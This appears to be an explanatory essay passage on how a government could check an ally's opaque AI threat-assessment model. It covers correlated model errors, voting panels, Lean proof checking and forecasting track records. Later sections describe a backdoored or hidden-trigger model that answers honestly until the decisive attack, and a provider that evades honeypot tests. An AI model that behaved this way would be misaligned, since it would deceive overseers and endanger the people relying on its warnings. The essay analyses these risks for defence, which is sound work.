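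Now suppose that in half the cases the three models stand or fall together, because the incident report is equally clear or equally misleading to all of them. In that half, the vote is wrong as often as a single model. The overall rate is

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2.8% = 6.4%

The damage to unanimous answers is much worse. The models now agree in 86.5% of cases, and 5.8% of the agreed answers are wrong, about 40 times the earlier share. The ministry's staff would also see half as many disagreements, so the check would appear to be working better. Adding models doesn't solve this, because at least 5% of the majority answers would be wrong even with a thousand models.

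Real questions don't divide so neatly into two halves. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a similar floor for a smoother case, in which each model has a score on each question and errs when the score falls below a cut-off. The score depends partly on something common to all the models and partly on the model's own luck. As the number of models grows, the majority's error rate approaches

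Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ)

where e is the error rate of one model, ρ is the correlation between two models' scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With e = 10%, the floor is 3.5% if ρ is 0.5 and 7.6% if ρ is 0.8.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers had the same hope for ordinary software. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from one specification, and the system follows the majority. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a direct test of whether such programs fail independently.

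Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. The experimenters accepted each program only after it passed 200 test cases. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases.

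Two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases, a difference of about 100 standard deviations. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together, so the students hadn't copied from their neighbours. They had misunderstood the same things. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases because a computer keeps only a limited number of digits. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot that 180 degrees also counts.

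The experiment covered one small task, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence when failures must be extremely rare. For example, to show that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs, a tester would need about three billion runs without a joint failure.

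The old objection to N-version programming was that it was expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are experimenting with it again because language models write programs cheaply.

### Language models that are wrong together

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above the random rate is to be expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but a shared mistake misleads the client whatever its cause.

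More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the team controlled for company and architecture. This complicates comparisons for clients, who would naturally want to use the best models available.

Simple agreement rates are hard to interpret, because two good models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues correct for this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) with a measure of the form

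κ = (c − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

where c is the agreement observed and c₀ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions agree in 82% of cases. If they stand or fall together half the time, as in the ministry's example, they agree in 91%, and κ is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. (The full version uses the probabilities the models give to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.) Across 130 models, κ between models from different developers rose with their ability.

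Similarity also affects AI judges, models that mark other models' answers. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after a correction for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A judge can't mark down a mistake that it would also make. If the ministry asked a second model to review the ally's paragraph of reasons, the review would have the same weakness.

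Later work measured what this does to larger panels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With φ = 0.391, nine votes are worth 2.18, and no number of additional models with the same correlation could raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, where independence predicts less than one. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. A client that takes unanimity among nine models for near-certainty would be wrong one time in eleven.

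Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a few of these shared errors may be reasonable readings. This ambiguity cannot explain similar results in other fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that models' rough numerical estimates tended to miss in the same direction, and calculated that 30 estimates from different models would be worth about 1.65 independent ones.

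The table compares majority votes with the best member of each panel. The first three rows are Kohli's tests.

| Test | Models | Majority vote correct | Best single model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The comparison slightly favors the best single model, because the researchers picked it after seeing the scores. A client that doesn't know which model is best still gains some accuracy from a vote. In the first test, the nine models averaged 67.5%, and the vote scored 72.0%.

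Correlations between pairs don't tell a client how often the whole panel will fail. Imagine three models that each get two of four questions wrong, with every pair sharing exactly one error. The shared error may be the same question for all three pairs, in which case one question defeats everybody. Or it may be a different question for each pair, and then no question does. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point in general and measures the whole-panel figure directly. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 17 (5.2%), while a calculation from pairwise correlations predicted a little over 2%. No vote or other way of choosing among the models' answers could have got those 17 right. (A mistake in the answer key would also count as a shared failure, so the true figure may be lower.)

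### Why the mistakes coincide

Some questions are harder or more misleading than others, as the missile programs showed. Models also share many things that separate teams of students do not.

Different models learn from overlapping text, much of it from the public internet, so a falsehood that is common there can reach all of them. Lawfare reports that state-backed outlets often plant falsehoods mainly to get them into AI models. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes the Pravda network, which in 2024 published 3.6 million articles spreading 207 false claims, or about 17,000 articles per claim.

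Products under different names may also share a base model, as Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 do. Kim and colleagues found that a shared architecture raised the rate of identical wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard, and that a shared company raised it by 6.6 points. They also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

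Distillation also causes models to share mistakes, because a new model trained on an older one's outputs learns its errors along with its knowledge. The two models may come from rival companies, and the tests of common descent described earlier may not detect the link.

The models in a panel usually also receive the same input. If the ministry's incident report leaves out the one log entry that matters, every model will lack it.

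### One origin counted as several

Intelligence services have long dealt with sources they can't inspect. Many use the Admiralty code, which Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) describe as widely used in defence and security since the 1940s. It gives each item a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information. *Intelligence source and information reliability* reproduces a version from a US Army manual, in which A means the source has a history of complete reliability, E means it has a history of invalid information, and F means there isn't enough information to judge it. Information gets the top credibility grade, 1, only if independent sources confirm it.

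The two ratings are separate because a report can be true or false whether its source is good or bad. In practice, people find it hard to judge them separately. Icard cites experiments in which officers treated the two as strongly correlated, despite instructions to judge each independently.

The ministry could grade the ally's ratings in the same way. The model would start at F, however much the ministry trusted the ally's officials. Its letter would change only on the basis of its record, not a proof of inference. The number would depend on the particular rating and the other evidence for it.

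A second model's agreement would justify a rating of 1 only if that model were independent of the first. Analysts guard against circular reporting, in which a claim from one source arrives through several channels and looks like several confirmations. Suppose an informant falsely tells the ally that a hostile group has given up its plans against the port. The ally passes the report to a third country, and both governments feed it to their models. The ministry asks both models and gets "low" twice. Both answers rest on the same informant's false report, even if the models have different designs and makers.

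Statistics on past errors won't reveal this, because the informant may have been truthful until now. The ministry should ask each government which reports its rating relied on, or at least whether the two ratings share an origin. It should then count origins rather than models. Governments protect their sources, so they may answer only yes or no.

### Allied intelligence services and AI

Published work on this subject consists largely of proposals. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), by the American think tank SCSP and the Australian think tank ASPI, suggests that the two countries' intelligence services agree on analytic standards for AI and exchange findings from their tests of AI systems. Such an exchange would give the ministry evidence about the ally's model without access to the weights. CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), which Britain's Joint Intelligence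 Organisation and GCHQ commissioned, examines how analysts should present AI-derived intelligence to senior decision-makers. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 article, warns that adversaries could use AI to increase mistrust between allies.

*Quiet Cognitive Coup of GenAI*, an article the CIA published in June 2026, lists "How do we validate machine-sourced judgments?" among the questions that current policy and tradecraft cannot answer.

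Closer cooperation between allies could make cross-checking harder. The Stack's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI essential to head off global shocks* covers a proposal for the US and UK, or the whole Five Eyes alliance, to run a joint platform for predicting conflicts, with people cross-checking the models. Cybernetica's *On Collaborative Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Operations Between Allies* argues that joint tools draw on wider data and build trust. Both benefits are plausible, but if five governments consult the same platform and reach the same conclusion, their agreement should count as only one opinion, because the platform's errors will reach all of them.

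### Voting against an attacker

Comparing models is most useful against somebody who controls only one of them. If the contractor's backdoor makes the ally's model answer "no" before a real attack, a ministry that relies on this model alone will always miss the attack. If the ministry also consults two honest models, each wrong 10% of the time, the result depends on the voting rule. The second column assumes that the honest models err independently, and the third assumes that in half the cases they are bound to be both right or both wrong.

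| Rule for raising the alarm | Attack missed, independent errors | Attack missed, half in common |
|---|---|---|
| All three say yes | 100% | 100% |
| At least two say yes | 19% | 14.5% |
| At least one says yes | 1% | 5.5% |

If the ministry acts only when the models agree, the attacker can block any action by making one model disagree. The ministry can avoid this by calling in its analysts whenever the models disagree.

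The right rule also depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If closing the port costs €1 million and would prevent €20 million in damage from an attack, closing it is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 5%. One "yes" out of three may then be enough. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a statistical model to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks and uses it to choose the voting threshold when false alarms and misses have different costs.

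An attacker who can influence all the models at once defeats every rule in the table. The attacker can do this through planted web pages, a corrupted base model, or a dishonest informant whose reports several governments share. An intruder who writes misleading entries into the port's logs doesn't need to tamper with any model, because the ministry will send the entries to all three.

### Choosing a model to compare with

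Two copies of one model are a poor panel, although running both can expose a faulty server (refereed delegation, described earlier, does this for exact computations). Picking a model from another company is the obvious improvement, but it may achieve less than one would expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, start from a formula for how often two models are both wrong:

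p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

In tests of 15 open models on true and false claims, simple classifiers read each model's verdict from its internal numbers. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates affected the share about as much as the correlation did.

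A client can use the formula to weigh a model's accuracy against how closely its errors correlate with those of the ally's model. Suppose the ally's model is wrong 10% of the time. One candidate is wrong 8% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.6, and another is wrong 12% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2. The first would share the ally's error in 5.7% of cases and the second in only 3.1%, so the less accurate model is the better check. It also makes more work, because it would disagree with the ally's model in 16% of cases instead of 7%, and people have to settle each disagreement.

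The ministry can use its 200 old incident reports to measure how many errors two models share. The ally's model got 36 of the reports wrong. If a second model gets 40 wrong and the two models' errors are independent, they should share about seven. If they share 20, the second model would have exposed only 16 of the first model's 36 mistakes.

When nobody knows the right answers, Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking models about opposite claims separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both is wrong about one of them, so two models that accept both share an error. In the models' text answers, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. It misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

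A client can also look for differences in how models write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how many patterns two models' replies shared by testing how much better the replies compressed together than apart. After a correction for length and character frequency, pairs with fewer shared patterns also shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on unrelated tests. Panels of five models chosen for having fewer shared patterns gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than panels of similar ability. The gain is modest, but a client can use the method with only API access and no answer key.

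A sensible second model for the ministry would be an open one from an unrelated developer, which it could run on its own machines without sharing the incident reports with another company. A third check could come from something other than a language model, such as a statistical forecast based on past attacks, or from an analyst who writes down a rating before seeing the others.

None of these models has the ally's secret intelligence, which is why the ministry wanted the ally's model. When the ally's model gives a rating of "high" and the others give "low", the ally may know more. The ministry's analysts should then ask the ally what its rating is based on, and settle the disagreement before they decide about the port.

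## Checking the answer itself and keeping a track record

The ministry would not need to know how the ally's model reached an answer if the answer came with evidence it could check. This is possible for some questions, such as factoring. If a model gives 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, anyone can multiply them to check. Finding the factors of a 600-digit number can be beyond the most powerful computers, but a laptop can multiply two 300-digit numbers in a fraction of a second. The check works whether the factors came from the named model, a cheaper substitute or a lucky guess.

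A threat rating as a whole can't be checked this way, but some of the reasons for it may be. If the model rates the threat "high" because the port's crane controller still accepts its factory password, an engineer can test this in about a minute. A correct detail doesn't prove that an attack is coming, but the port can change the password anyway. A rating of "low" is harder to support this way, because it mostly depends on the absence of warning signs.

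### From software tests to proofs

If a model writes a program, the client can run it on test cases with known results. But the tests cover only the cases somebody tried, so a program can pass them and still fail later, as most of Knight and Leveson's missile programs did.

For some tasks the client can check every output instead. If the program sorts incident reports by date, a short second program can confirm that the dates are in order and that the list contains exactly the original reports. This check catches every wrong result, even if the sorting program has many mistakes.

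A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases. In Lean, the language that FlashProve's developers used for their theorems, an author writes a formal statement and then a proof made of small steps. A program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems, so the client doesn't have to follow the proof or trust its author. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, notes in *Lean* that the kernel is small and that other programs can check an exported proof independently.

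### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. Outside mathematicians could read the proofs even though they could not inspect the model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). It published something on only about 9% of them. A forecaster who published only the best 9% of predictions would have a worthless record, because luck alone produces some successes. Publishing selectively does no such harm with proofs, since a valid proof stays valid however many attempts failed before it.

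OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, points out that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of these three did. A complete Lean proof would have exposed the error, because Lean's kernel rejects any step that does not follow from earlier ones.

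A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't prove its main theorem. Of 290 results with code, Xena counts about 38 for which the code never states the main theorem. One manuscript is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code covers only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and it promised to add more Lean proofs later. By contrast, every result in OpenAI's August release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, came with a Lean proof.

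### What a person still has to confirm

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* states that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody intended. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A natural-looking Lean version lets a, b and c be zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

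Someone would soon notice this slip, because nobody can prove a false statement. A slip that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally adds a condition that no number can meet, such as n being both above 3 and below 2, the statement is automatically true and Lean will accept a one-line proof.

In advanced mathematics, someone may have to read thousands of lines of definitions to confirm that a theorem is stated correctly. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the crucial ones carefully, and considers the successful proof the best evidence that they are right. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how Axiom's system translates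 a question from ordinary language into Lean before proving it. A client of such a system has to check the translation, or it may receive a correct proof of something it didn't ask about.

The Lean Language Reference classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends a tool called comparator for them:

1. The client writes the statement and all its definitions in a file and leaves the proof blank.
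2. The provider returns a file with the same statement and a proof.
3. Comparator builds the provider's file in a sealed-off environment, so that harmful code can't reach the client's system.
4. It confirms that the statement and its definitions have not changed and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. In its strictest mode, several independently written kernels check the proof.

Even this can fail. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes a bug that let a malicious program get any statement past Lean's own kernel, even with comparator. One of the independent kernels lacked this bug but had another that the same false proof could exploit. Ramana Kumar had discovered the problem and, with help from AI, published a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after receiving a report of the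 bug, according to an account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. By September, developers had used AI to find three more such flaws, which they fixed in Lean 4.34.0 (2026). A client with an important proof should therefore recheck it whenever a new kernel version comes out.

### Models that supply their own proofs

Amit and colleagues have proposed self-proving models, which learn to give a proof with each answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that a fixed program, written by people, questions the model about every answer and accepts or rejects it. A simple case is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others:

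1. The client sends the numbers 391 and 299.
2. The model answers 23 and adds two helper numbers, −3 and 4.
3. The checking program confirms that 23 divides both numbers: 391 = 17 × 23 and 299 = 13 × 23.
4. It confirms that −3 × 391 + 4 × 299 = 23.

The last equation rules out a larger common divisor, because any number that divides both 391 and 299 also divides the left side and so must divide 23. One message from the model is enough here, but in harder cases the program sends random follow-up questions, as the client does in the sumcheck protocol.

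The checking program has to reject wrong answers from every possible provider, including a malicious one. But the model's success rate at proving its correct answers is only an average over typical questions, so a model that succeeds 99% of the time may fail on the question that matters to the client. The client will at least notice that the proof is missing. The larger limitation is that nobody knows how to write a checking program for a question like "Will there be an attack within three days?"

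Researchers can instead train a second model to do the checking, in what they call a prover–verifier game. One model writes solutions and the other estimates how likely they are to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) calls the first model checkable if some verifier accepts all its correct answers and no deceptive proof can make that verifier accept a wrong one. Training a verifier doesn't guarantee that it meets this standard, so the client may be unable to vouch for either model.

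### Checking a model with less data than training takes

A client that can't check individual answers may still be able to check a model's accuracy. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) studies when this takes less data than training the model would. In the paper's scenario, a client buys a model from a company. Even a proof that the company trained the model correctly would not show that the model is good, so the client has to check its quality directly.

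This is easy if the client knows that some model of the given type makes almost no errors. The client tests the purchased model on random examples with known answers. About 11,500 examples are enough to accept a model with an error rate of at most 8% and reject one above 10%, each with 90% reliability, however complicated the model is. Training, by contrast, needs at least on the order of d/ε examples, where ε is the acceptable error rate and d, the VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs that models of this type can label in every possible way. If d is a million and ε is 10%, that is about ten million examples.

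Checking a model is harder when nobody knows how good a model could be. An error rate of 15% may be the best anyone can achieve with the available information, or it may be poor. The client needs evidence of how well the best model of that type would perform, without having to find that model.

Suppose the ally sells the ministry a simple rule that predicts an attack whenever the day's failed logins reach a certain threshold. The rule is wrong on 15% of days. The ally says that no other threshold would bring this below 12%, and offers two facts as evidence:

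- On 12% of days, an attack followed although there were fewer than 40 failed logins.
- On 12% of days, no attack followed although there were at least 60.

A threshold of 40 or more misses every attack in the first group, and a lower one gives a false alarm on every day in the second. Every threshold is therefore wrong on at least 12% of days, and the ally's rule is within three percentage points of the best. The ministry only has to estimate the two percentages from a random sample of days, without trying every threshold.

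Goldwasser and colleagues call this kind of evidence a certificate of loss. For a class of models that combines many thresholds, they prove that a client with a certificate needs roughly the square root of the number of examples it would need to estimate the best possible error on its own. In another protocol, the company must choose inputs and get their correct labels to learn, but the client can verify the result using only random examples.

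They also found a class of models for which verification takes almost as much data as learning. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) adds protocols for certain Boolean functions, which turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer. Nobody has a comparable protocol for a large language model. The ministry can still use the simplest part of the theory by testing the ally's model on the ministry's own cases. The model rated 164 of 200 reports correctly, so its accuracy on similar reports is between about 76% and 87%, with 95% confidence.

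### Scoring forecasts

Nobody can check a forecast when it arrives, but after three days the ministry knows whether the attack happened. To keep score, it should ask the model for a probability instead of "high" or "low". The Brier score of N forecasts is

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the forecast probability, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

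| Forecast | Attack? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | yes | 0.04 |
| 30% | no | 0.09 |
| 10% | no | 0.01 |
| 60% | no | 0.36 |

The average of the four is 0.125. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

A forecaster can't improve its expected score by exaggerating. If the true chance of an attack is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q.

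When attacks are rare, a model can get an average score that looks excellent without ever giving a warning. Suppose attacks follow 1% of reports. A model that always forecasts 0% scores 0.0100, and one that always forecasts 1% scores 0.0099. A model that forecasts 60% before attacks and 1% otherwise scores 0.0017. The ministry should therefore compare the ally's score with the score for always forecasting the usual rate of attacks, and should look separately at the forecasts made before real attacks.

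It may take years to observe enough attacks to build a track record. The ministry can speed this up by secretly mixing old reports with known outcomes into its daily requests, including many from shortly before an attack. The test works only if the ally doesn't know the outcomes and can't tell old reports from new ones. The ministry should use each old report only once, because the ally keeps a copy and may later learn what happened. It should also limit the number of attack cases it sends, since a sudden rise could reveal the test.

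### Bots against professional forecasters

The forecasting platform Metaculus builds track records for AI systems that it can't fully inspect. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The winning bot is not open source. Metaculus reports its maker's description of how it works, but ranks the bot only on its forecasts.

Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions as the bots. Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots and picked a team of the ten best bots by their results on the *other* questions, so a bot could not join the team through lucky guesses on the shared ones. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's average score in each tournament. On this scale, which differs from the Brier score,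 zero means the teams did equally well and a negative number means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots had almost caught up by spring 2026. The 95% confidence interval for that season's gap runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so 99 questions were too few to show which team was better. The summer gap could also easily have been due to chance. Still, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot that summer. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best, another sign that adding more models does not by itself make a panel more reliable.

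de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports a similar result from another test, ForecastBench, where AI agents had become statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters by July. (de Neufville works with a company that makes forecasting bots.) Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that Metaculus asks only short-term questions. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by people, adds that AI has not matched its best forecasters in its work for clients, though it calls this a small sample.

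The objection matters little to a ministry that wants three-day forecasts. The ministry should worry more that the tournament questions are about public events with plenty of news coverage, whereas its own reports are about intruders who try to hide. Good results on Metaculus would be a reason to try a model, but the ministry would still need to keep a record of how the model does on those reports.

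### What a record without failures shows

Suppose the ally's model has given 3,000 ratings without a serious failure. A model that fails at random 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of such a record, by the formula for spot checks, so the ministry can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A single failure in the 3,000 would raise that limit to about 0.16%. With no failures in n trials, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would therefore take about three million trials without a failure.

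Collecting 3,000 ratings at three a day takes almost three years. Most of those ratings can't be used to check whether the model misses attacks, the failure the ministry fears most, because no attack follows most reports. If attacks follow 1% of reports, only about 30 of the 3,000 ratings test for this failure. A model that caught all 30 attacks could still miss up to 9.5% of attacks.

These limits hold only if future cases resemble past ones. An intruder may invent a new method, or the port may replace its control system. If the ally updates its model, the ministry should start the count again, because the old record is for a model that the ministry no longer uses.

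### Good behaviour until the decisive case

The calculation also assumes that failures are accidental, but a hostile provider can choose when to fail. It can give honest ratings for three years, then answer "low" on the morning of an attack it wants to succeed. A model with a hidden trigger can do the same without further action by whoever planted the trigger.

Suppose the ministry initially believes there is a 1% chance that the contractor sabotaged the model. A careful saboteur would make the model behave exactly like an unsabotaged one until the decisive day, so a perfect record is equally likely in either case. After 3,000 good ratings, the ministry's estimate should still be 1%. The record helps the ministry judge unsabotaged models, but it can't help detect this kind of sabotage.

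A track record discourages cheating by a provider that has more to lose from discovery than it can gain. A reseller that saves a few cents per reply by cheating has good reason to protect its contract, but a government that wants the port attacked may be willing to lose the contract for one successful deception. A long record also makes the deception more valuable, because the ministry may by then have dismissed analysts or dropped other precautions.

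The ministry could regularly send invented reports that look as serious as a real emergency. If only one in 50 such reports is real, a provider that lies whenever the stakes look high will probably be caught lying about an invented one. But a provider working with the attackers already knows the date of the attack, so it can answer every other report honestly. Similarly, an attacker with a trigger can put it in the port's logs on that day alone. The ministry should therefore never drop a precaution solely because the ally's model answers "low", however good the model's record is.
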